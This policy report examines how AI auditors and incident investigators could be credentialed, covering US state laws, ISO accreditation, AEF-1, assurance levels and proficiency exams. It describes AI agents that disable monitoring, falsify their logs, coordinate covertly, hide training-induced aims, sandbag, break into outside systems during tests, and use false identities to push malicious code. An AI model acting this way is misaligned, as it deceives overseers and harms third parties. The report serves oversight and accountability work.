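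The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and lapses in cyber security. The cyber security ground would let the agency look into an incident like the theft of METR's access key.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary, so no developer has to hire a verification organisation. Under the 2025 version of the bill, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final law instead treats an audit as relevant evidence that doesn't settle the case. This change gives developers less reason to seek an assessment, but it also reduces what they gain from a lenient one.

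### Illinois requires the audit but keeps no list

Illinois took the opposite approach with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It was the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

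The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in AI model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside researchers, which is a sensible way to combine auditing and technical skills. But the definition refers to the firm's experience and doesn't expressly require those experts to work on the audit. California's duty to assign a competent team is clearer. Illinois also forbids the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the findings.

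Illinois has no register and no agency that approves auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent. A developer that hired an unqualified firm could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026), which is a small deterrent for a company with OpenAI's revenue.

Illinois does more than California to secure access for auditors. Developers there must give auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

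| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must hire an auditor | Nobody, but covered audits need a registered one | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
| Evidence of skill | The auditor's own filing | Qualifications that the agency can verify | "Demonstrated competence", which the developer judges first |
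| Access | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the contract allows | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Publication of the report | Not required | Not required | Summary and redacted copy |

### An incident on a Monday

In this invented case, a large developer in San Francisco discovers on Monday 5 March 2029 that one of its coding agents has switched off a monitoring tool, falsified its own logs and copied files from a payroll supplier. Staff shut the agent down at 10 a.m. The numbers of auditors in the case are also invented.

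The company searches the register that afternoon and finds 40 auditors who list the state's frontier AI law. Many check policies and paperwork. By Tuesday evening, staff have read the filings and picked out five firms that describe work on AI agents. The register has no separate category for incident investigators, and auditors don't have to state how quickly a team could start.

On Wednesday the company calls all five. Two helped design its monitoring tool, so they cannot judge why it failed. A third has no staff free. A fourth hired the company's former head of monitoring, who left eight months ago, so the firm can take the job only if it keeps her off the team. The conflict rules are already in place, but the company and the two remaining firms still have to agree on scope, access, security checks, confidentiality and price.

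If the agent's deception points to a materially higher risk of catastrophe, Illinois requires the company to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, which in this case means by 10 a.m. Thursday. California's frontier law provides for incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Legislature exempted those reports from the public records law, so the public may not hear about the incident.

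A cooperative company could have signed a contract with one of the two firms by Friday. The register might have saved the company a day or two of searching, or more if it had never worked with an evaluator.

If the company refuses to let anyone in, the agency cannot order it to admit an auditor, hand over logs or preserve the version of the model that was running on Monday. The law lets the agency investigate registered auditors but gives it no power over developers. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the frontier law and could use the register to find an expert witness, but probably too late to save the agent's working memory. The state also wouldn't know whether either firm was any good. Both may have written impressive descriptions of themselves, but nobody has tested whether they can spot falsified logs. A designation under SB 813 would be somewhat better evidence, since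 the agency would have had documents to verify, but the criteria for designation concern assessing risks rather than reconstructing events.

The register could even slow the company down. If the best specialist in falsified agent logs had never registered, the company could not safely ask them to judge whether its controls had complied with the law. The specialist could then apply, but the law sets no deadline for the agency to process an application. Evaluators who might want this work should register in advance, even if they rarely conduct compliance audits.

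The auditor the company already uses in Illinois might be the quickest to start, because by March 2029 it would have a contract, approved staff and some knowledge of the company's controls. If it had recently approved those controls, it could still help secure the records while one of the two firms from the register investigated the cause.

California could close much of the gap by requiring each large developer to choose a registered auditor in advance and file the agreed access terms. The register would then list an auditor for each developer who could start soon after an incident. Establishing the auditor's skill would still require accreditation and testing.

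### Would a register shrink the supply?

Opponents of credentials argue that there are already too few AI evaluators and that formal requirements will drive some of them away. A large audit firm has compliance staff to fill in forms, but a university researcher with an unusual skill may decide that a single job is not worth the trouble. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected to mandatory audits of private companies, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of conduct and enough resources.

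This objection is fairly weak against AB 1405 itself, because the application is short and the agency can charge only what the scheme costs. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, argued that a list would help companies that have never commissioned an audit find an auditor, which could bring more work to small firms. There is no evidence yet on either effect because the register does not open until 2029. But companies can learn little about an auditor's quality from a register that keeps almost nobody out. If California adds a serious test, the risk to supply will grow.

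The objection is stronger against SB 813. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that the minimum standards for independent evaluation have come mainly from organisations that can already meet them. They studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, examining who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. Only two projects, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one on sentiment in South African languages, had African control of both the design and these resources, and only those two reached a high level of independence.

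They also examined three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In the most recent, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. Canada also has no documented runs in any of the three tests, so national income doesn't fully explain who gets to run the models.

Adan and colleagues relied on public documents, which may leave out some of what the participants did. They also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so the link they find between independence and control of resources is partly true by definition. They did not study registers or licensing. Their evidence supports the narrower point that people with relevant skill can fail to qualify because someone else controls the equipment and access.

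California could easily reproduce this problem. Under SB 813, the agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and the working groups that advise it must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. If the criteria required experience with unreleased models, only evaluators who had already been given access by a developer could qualify, so developers would in effect decide who could join the state's register. The agency could avoid this by accepting good work on public or open models as evidence of skill, and by lending computing power to candidates who take a practical test.

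### Protection for researchers outside the register

California could also protect researchers who never register. AB 1405 probably leaves most of them free to work, because someone who tests a public chatbot on her own initiative is not assessing a company's internal controls. But as Adan and colleagues note, researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour. Neither of the new California laws creates such a rule, which would bar a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts for testing its systems in good faith.

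A safe harbour and a register can coexist because they cover different people. The register is for auditors who work inside a company under contract and see its secrets, so some vetting is reasonable. The safe harbour would protect people who work from outside with the access any customer has. It would need conditions, or an attacker could claim to be doing research. For example, researchers might have to avoid other people's data, stop once they had confirmed a flaw, and give the company a fixed time to respond before publishing.

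In the San Francisco case, suppose a graduate student had noticed in February that the public version of the model sometimes falsified its logs. She might have kept quiet to avoid losing the account she needed for her thesis, but legal protection would have let her warn the company before the incident. If the company had ignored her, the investigator would at least have had transcripts from before 5 March that the company could not have altered.

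With only black-box access, she could not show what the agent did inside the company. A registered auditor with access to the internal logs could use her transcripts as a lead and check the logs for the same pattern.

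## Accreditation standards and tests of competence

California's agency has to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for verification organisations. The best established come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint AI standards are part of an approval system that other industries have used for decades, in which each body checks the one below it. Approval under this system is good evidence that an auditor can check a company's procedures, but very little evidence that it can explain why a model misbehaved.

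### The accreditation chain

The company's own obligations are in ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, which sets out what an AI management system should contain. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that a company uses to control some part of its work. The company gets its certificate in three steps:

1. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that a certification body is competent to audit AI management systems. The certification body must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI.
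2. The certification body sends auditors to the company. They read policies and records, interview staff, and compare what they find with ISO/IEC 42001.
3. If the company meets the standard, the certification body issues a certificate, normally for three years, and returns at least once a year to check that the company still complies.

ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025. It is meant to help certification bodies demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability (IEC, 2025), and accreditation bodies can use it as their criteria (ISO, 2025). It includes specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because the market is new (BSI, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the subjects that make AI harder to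 audit.

BSI, Britain's national standards body, argues that the market needs this. BSI (2025) reports a shortage of qualified auditors and says hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers. One of its directors warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and sells copies of the standards, so it gains from the remedy it recommends. Its complaint is still fair, because a customer can't easily tell a good AI auditor from a bad one. The chain at least requires a certifier to satisfy someone other than its clients.

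To be accredited, an auditor has to show skill at auditing procedures. After the June alert about OpenAI's agents, for example, on-call staff advised that the cyber test could continue. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 might well have concluded that the company had a monitoring procedure and had followed it. To judge whether the advice was sound, the auditor would have needed to understand the significance of agents using a shared service as a message board.

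Governments have reason to build on existing accreditation chains. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 for assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. The most explicit certification scheme was the Dubai International Financial Centre's 2026 framework, which relies on a data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certification bodies. Using that power is faster than creating a new authority. But a commissioner used to judging privacy certifiers may have no staff who can tell whether an applicant understands how models learn to deceive.

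### What laboratory accreditation would add

Accreditation bodies also approve laboratories, such as those that test drinking water, under ISO/IEC 17025, a standard closer to what an investigator does. A laboratory must show that its methods work for their intended use and estimate the uncertainty of its results. It must also compare its results with other laboratories' or take part in proficiency tests where suitable ones exist. Accreditation covers only named kinds of test, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not automatically accredited to test for bacteria.

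Validating a method in this way might have helped in the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood's first search for deception missed the agents' small falsifications of their own records. A laboratory would have had to run the search beforehand on transcripts with known falsifications and on others with none, then report how often it was wrong. The investigators would then have known roughly how much to trust a search that found nothing.

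The laboratory model suits automated evaluations best. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that these evaluations use repeatable methods and score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another language model. The document introduces guidance from an international network of government institutes for third-party evaluators. A scoring model is a measuring instrument, so an accredited laboratory would have to check it against answers that people had already marked correctly.

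Repeating a test on an AI model is harder than testing the same water sample twice. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model's version, its settings or chance. A laboratory could account for chance by running each test many times and reporting the spread, but it would need the developer to tell it when the version had changed.

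An investigator who finds a new behaviour may have to invent a test for it, and no accreditation body can have approved that test in advance. Accreditation bodies could approve methods for more routine work, such as preserving copies, searching transcripts and estimating how much of the activity the transcripts cover. METR and Redwood used a random sample of messages to check completeness, which would make a good standard method because other teams could repeat it on other incidents.

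### AEF-1 and the terms of an evaluation

Evaluators have also begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, promised a new standard at its public launch in San Diego, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party AI evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the current text, version 1, to 4 December 2025.

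According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. That endorsement gives the standard some weight outside the group that wrote it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes several provisions of the AEF-1 standard. Payment cannot depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators decide how to test for a property and what counts as success, so a developer cannot just ask them to confirm its own tests. Reports should identify the evaluator and state the scope, the limits on access and the constraints on publication. Several people, including Miles Brundage, helped write both AEF-1 and the paper, so the paper's favourable treatment of the standard is not independent.

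These provisions govern the engagement but do not test the evaluator's skill. An incompetent team could choose its own methods, disclose every limit on its access and still miss the cause. The provisions would still be a good starting point for a standing agreement, because they would settle in advance some of the terms that METR and Redwood had to negotiate with OpenAI in July.

AEF-1 might not have changed the most disputed of those terms, OpenAI's exclusion of the behaviour's origins in training from the scope. Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 for the evaluator's freedom to choose methods, but they present the freedom to adjust the scope as their own recommendation. OpenAI kept the exclusion even though METR and Redwood chose their methods and published their terms.

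Outsiders also struggle to check whether an evaluation complies with AEF-1. When Adan and colleagues applied the standard to their African projects, it fitted some of them imperfectly because it was designed for third parties evaluating developers' systems. The contracts were secret, so they had to judge access and independence from what they could observe. Requiring developers to publish the terms of access, with sensitive details removed, would make the standard much easier to enforce.

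### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluations could both comply with AEF-1 yet deserve very different amounts of confidence. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an audit can establish and what it could still miss.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal information | Capabilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
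| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, internal documents, interviews across departments | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
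| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They expected AAL-3 to be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

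The levels help readers avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor correctly assesses the part it examined but misjudges the company as a whole. One form is "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines the best-known or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, an unreleased research model did most of the damage, so an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's main public product could have been accurate without giving any warning.

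The scale is less useful for post-incident investigations. METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI were too short for even AAL-1, but they learned far more about the attack from the transcripts than they could have from black-box testing. A scale for incidents would be more useful if it graded how complete the evidence was, whether the investigators could run the models involved, and whether the scope covered the cause and the remedy. The same investigation would then score well on its record of the agents' actions and poorly on everything else.

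The levels also grade the audit without specifying who is fit to carry it out. A small team with standard conflict disclosures could do an AAL-1 audit, but AAL-2 calls for accredited organisations. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would start with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Its specialty endorsements might cover capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's), control, information security, cyber security and biosecurity.

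That list should also include post-incident investigation, since an alignment specialist may never have worked with incomplete logs. The programme has a sensible answer to the fear that credentials will shrink the supply of evaluators. People without accreditation could still do technical analysis within an audit, and the programme could train academics who already have many of the skills. A university researcher could help with an investigation while someone accredited took responsibility for it.

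### A blind test of auditing teams

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes much closer to measuring an investigator's skill. Anthropic researchers and outside collaborators gave a language model a hidden aim and asked teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The aim was to get high scores from reward models, which automatically grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and to avoid revealing its aim when asked. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of separate habits.

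Four teams had three days to investigate, without knowing the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

| Teams | Access | Found the hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | Weights and training data | All three |
| One team | Black-box | No |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into behaving in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. The researchers compared eight auditing techniques in a follow-up study whose investigators already knew the answer.

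The result suggests that deep access helps a great deal, which fits the hypothetical case of the financial assistant, where only the party with white-box access found the cause. But with only four teams, luck could easily explain the result. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. The experiment also can't separate the effect of access from that of skill, because each team worked under only one set of conditions.

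The task was easier than a real investigation because the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, and a team that found those documents was close to the answer. After a real incident, the cause may be a combination of training changes that nobody wrote down, as OpenAI suspected when its GPT-4o model became too flattering. Teams in a game also have reason to expect something to find, whereas a real investigator may have to decide whether the model was at fault at all.

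The format is nevertheless a promising one for testing investigators. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies it to models that deliberately underperform in tests.

### From a game to an exam

An examiner would need more than one flaw per candidate to turn such a game into a proficiency test. Suppose the examiner plants ten flaws and sets the pass mark at eight. If a team finds each flaw independently with probability *p*, its chance of finding exactly *k* of them is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws from ten. Its chance of passing is the sum of the results for eight, nine and ten.

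| Chance of finding each flaw | Passes by finding 8 of 10 | Passes by finding 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 5% |

The ten-flaw exam separates strong teams from weak ones fairly well, but its value to someone choosing an investigator also depends on who takes it. If only a quarter of the candidates are strong, with a 0.9 probability of finding each flaw, and the rest have a 0.6 probability, about 35% of the teams that pass will be weak. Doubling the number of flaws reduces that share to about 14%. The longer exam costs more to build, but a list of approved teams is not much use after an incident if a third of them are weak.

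Retakes weaken the exam too. A team at 0.6 that takes three exams, each with new flaws, has a 42% chance of passing at least one. An examiner could require a long wait between attempts or publish every score.

The assumption that a team finds each flaw independently matters even more. If the examiner plants all ten flaws by the same method, a team may find all of them or none, depending on whether it knows how to detect that method. In that extreme case, a team with a 0.6 chance of finding each flaw passes 60% of the time instead of 17%. The examiner should therefore vary the causes of the flaws, which could include training data, a system prompt, a retrieval store, or a tool that an agent uses.

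An exam should also include models with no planted flaw. A team that reports 50 suspicions about every model might catch all ten flaws but still be useless in practice, because a company would spend weeks investigating the other 40. False findings are a particular danger for teams that rely on AI agents, as METR and Redwood did.

Part of the exam should test whether candidates notice missing evidence, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. An examiner could give candidates only 30% of a set of transcripts, along with an independent record of what the agents did. A team that wrote a confident report without comparing the two would fail that part, however well it analysed the transcripts.

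Every candidate should get the same access, or the exam will partly measure how much each was allowed to see. The credential should state the level of access, because a team that finds flaws with full access to the weights may do poorly with logs alone. Candidates should be able to use the tools they would use in a real case, including AI agents, and should have only a few days, since real cases require them to work quickly.

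The hardest practical problem is deciding who builds the test models with planted flaws. AI companies have the most experience of training models, but a company that wrote the exam could favour evaluators whose methods it already knew. An independent examiner could plant flaws in models whose weights anyone can download, but these may be less capable than the companies' best models, so a pass would leave some doubt about whether the evaluator could handle harder cases. The examiner would also have to replace the flaws regularly, because former candidates will talk about them.

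### How soon a credential expires

A certificate for an AI system can become inaccurate as soon as the company changes the system, even if the model stays the same. For example, the company might give the model a new tool or relax the filter that blocks dangerous requests. ISO/IEC 42001's three-year cycle is reasonable for policies and responsibilities, which usually change slowly, but Brundage and colleagues warn that other conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

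Under a proposal for live certification, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system. If any of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. Similarly, an approved aviation organisation must seek an amendment when changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

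Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on which changes are large enough to count. If the threshold is too low, certificates will lapse every week and customers will ignore the warnings. Even so, the list of conditions would be valuable after an incident, because an investigator could compare it with the configuration in use at the time and see at once what the company had changed since the last audit.

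An investigator's credential goes out of date when the team or its tools change. The team of three that investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, would be a different team if one member left, so a credential should name the people who earned it. A team that passed an exam using analysis agents built on one model may also do better or worse with agents built on its successor.

Changes in the models under investigation could be the most important reason to retest accredited investigators. METR and Redwood learned much of what they know about the agents' motives from the agents' written reasoning. If a developer introduced models that reasoned without producing readable text, much of the skill of investigators who had passed an exam by reading transcripts could suddenly stop being useful. An accreditation scheme should therefore require a new exam after such a change, as well as at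 regular intervals.

Annual exams, like the annual renewal for investigators of payment card breaches, seem a sensible minimum. They would catch a large decline but often miss a small one, since a team that had slipped from 0.9 to 0.8 would still pass about two times in three. Publishing scores would help a regulator see a decline over several years, even if the team passed every exam.

### The case for an audit standards board

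Someone has to write such exams, keep them secret, decide when credentials expire and remove bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Governments would approve its standards, and it could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their credentials. As a nonprofit it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it hire people who could otherwise work for an AI company.

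There are two arguments against relying on fixed standards alone. Auditors and companies learn to satisfy whatever a standard measures, even when doing so doesn't improve safety. Standards also tend to change over years, while AI capabilities change within months. An exam written into law might still cover 2026 models in 2030, but an accreditation board could update its tests while keeping its goals constant.

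Inspectors could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the two reach the same conclusions. In the Hugging Face case, the first team had little time to check its labels for the agents' motives, so a second team could label the same transcripts independently. If the two teams often disagreed, readers would know to treat the finding about motives as a guess.

The accounting board reported deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022, according to a press release that Brundage and colleagues cite. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But auditors still often fall short, even though accounting has had detailed standards and professional exams for generations. AI auditing standards are newer, so AI auditors will probably do worse, which strengthens the case for inspecting them rather than trusting credentials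 alone.

A board could also be captured by the industries it oversees. Brundage and colleagues propose giving people from outside AI and auditing significant representation on it, letting several governments appoint members, and funding it from several sources. These precautions are reasonable but don't solve the shortage of experts. Nearly everyone who can judge an investigation into a misbehaving model has worked for an AI company or an evaluator, so the board's inspectors would often be reviewing former colleagues.

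A board with the power to punish auditors would require legislation, and California's legislators removed a standards commission from SB 813 before passing it. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors, with reports on the field at least quarterly. A proficiency test could also start without a new law. A university or a government AI institute could build the models, invite evaluators to take part and publish the scores. Evaluators could refuse, but an insurer or a developer choosing an investigator would then have good reason to ask why.

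## Evaluators whose own tests went wrong

A team could pass such an exam and still cause an incident while testing a model. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular, a security firm that AI companies hire to examine models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its own tests had tried to deceive real people. An evaluator whose test goes wrong holds much of the evidence and has an interest in how others explain the incident.

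### One testing firm and four developers

Irregular builds simulated company networks and asks a model to break in and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. The models should have had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. A few models found the real site and broke in through basic weaknesses.

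According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It told Irregular on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached before publication had not noticed the intrusions.

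| Developer | Date of the breaches | Outside organisations entered | How the public learned | Cause the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Three | Its own announcement, 30 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access |
| OpenAI | Not published | One | Its own announcement, 4 August | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | Not published | One | A press report, which Meta confirmed on 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
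| Google | May | Three | Press reports, which Google had confirmed by 18 September | A bug in the test environment |

Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported the Meta case first, citing a source who said the model had also changed the other company's internal systems. In Google's case, the model guessed passwords or found them in public code. Google says it stopped each time it realised that a target was real, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. The Romanian broadcaster also reports that Google says it did not announce the breaches because they had caused no damage. That is a poor reason, because a warning could have helped other testers.

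Irregular was slow to tell the public how far the problem went. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported on 7 August that the firm declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Irregular later said it had already told all the affected developers, including Google, in late July. It may have owed Google confidentiality, in which case only a reporting duty that overrides such contracts would have made it answer.

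Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to human oversight and says the breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic reported three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident and that the account contains nothing an outsider could check. He is right on both points. Without a count of incidents and simulations, nobody can verify the rate.

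The common cause still matters. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four companies losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, whereas one misconfigured environment is a supplier-management problem. Someone who read the four announcements separately could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### The AI Security Institute's test

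According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. AISI had deliberately left internet access on because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted conditions close to those of a real attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity.

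| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to seek approval for it. A human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

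AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The team was relying on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and no prompt told it what it must not do online. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompts only partly explain the misbehaviour.

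AISI has since begun adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring to its cyber tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour. It planned an independent review by METR, but the review does not appear to have been published.

### METR's near-misses and what a security report covers

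METR's two security incidents involved human attackers, not agents under test. METR says an initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. The attackers stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud server, where a faulty application had disabled its own login check. They used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR did not notice sooner because its evaluations normally cause heavy use and the credits were free, so it received no bill.

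In May, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through its public website. The database was not supposed to hold anything sensitive, but it contained some outputs from restricted models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. Attackers had probed the same entry point, though METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and expanded its monitoring.

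METR had a SOC 2 Type I certification throughout. Under SOC 2, an independent auditor reports on how an organisation protects the data it handles. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the organisation's controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether those controls worked over a period, usually several months.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025) covers the design of security controls for one platform as of 1 August 2025. It could not show whether staff followed METR's rules in March 2026. A Type II report would be better evidence, but one limited to the same platform might also have missed a researcher's personal server. An approving body should therefore ask for a Type II report and make sure it covers every system where the evaluator keeps access keys or confidential results.

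### What to check besides skill

The most detailed requirements so far come from a developer, Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should run without internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify the isolation before each one. The evaluator should also confirm that the task is solvable and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Checking solvability would have helped at AISI and in the Hugging Face case, because agents in both had tasks that were impossible or seemed so.

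Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions. Its own prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, which made it easier for the model to treat real websites as part of the exercise. The instruction "Do not use the internet" would still have been clear when the connection worked.

An approving body could test containment by giving each candidate a test network with a hidden route to a decoy server. A candidate that started its evaluation without finding the route would fail. Passing would be stronger evidence than a signed commitment to good practice.

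Monitoring has to be automatic because the failures are rare. Suppose an evaluator runs 50,000 simulations and five go out of bounds. Staff who read a random 1% of the transcripts have about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of seeing at least one of the five. Irregular adds that ordinary security software is a poor substitute because it flags the attacks the models are supposed to carry out. A monitor needs to distinguish allowed targets from others, and it should be able to stop a run.

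Anthropic was able to find breaches from April in late July because the logs had been kept. An evaluator that deleted its records after 60 days would have lost the records of the earliest breaches. The records should include the model's written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues note is usually missing from public incident databases. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident, and those terms would fit well in a standing agreement.

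Insurance should cover harm to outsiders as well as mistakes in the evaluator's reports. The organisations that the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test. According to Martin, neither Irregular nor the three developers then known to be involved would say whether any of those organisations was considering legal action. An evaluator without insurance might be unable to compensate them. Small nonprofits may struggle to buy this cover, so a developer that asks for a dangerous test could be required to pay for it.

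Evaluators should have to report incidents to the developer, the people affected and the approving body. A three-day limit, like Visa's for card breaches, would be demanding but realistic. Anthropic told Irregular three days after identifying its incidents. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity, according to OpenAI (2026). The approving body could then publish a short notice within 30 days, without naming victims, even if a developer objected. Under that rule, the public would have learned of Google's case by the end of August.

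### Rules for suspension

Losing approval is the final sanction in payment card investigations, and AI evaluators need milder ones before it. An approving body could adopt these rules:

1. After an unsanctioned action against an outsider, the evaluator stops that kind of test until someone independent has checked its containment.
2. It keeps its approval for unrelated work, such as reviewing documents or testing models without tools.
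3. The approving body suspends all its approvals if it knowingly misses a reporting deadline, cannot produce its logs, or repeats a failure that it claimed to have fixed.
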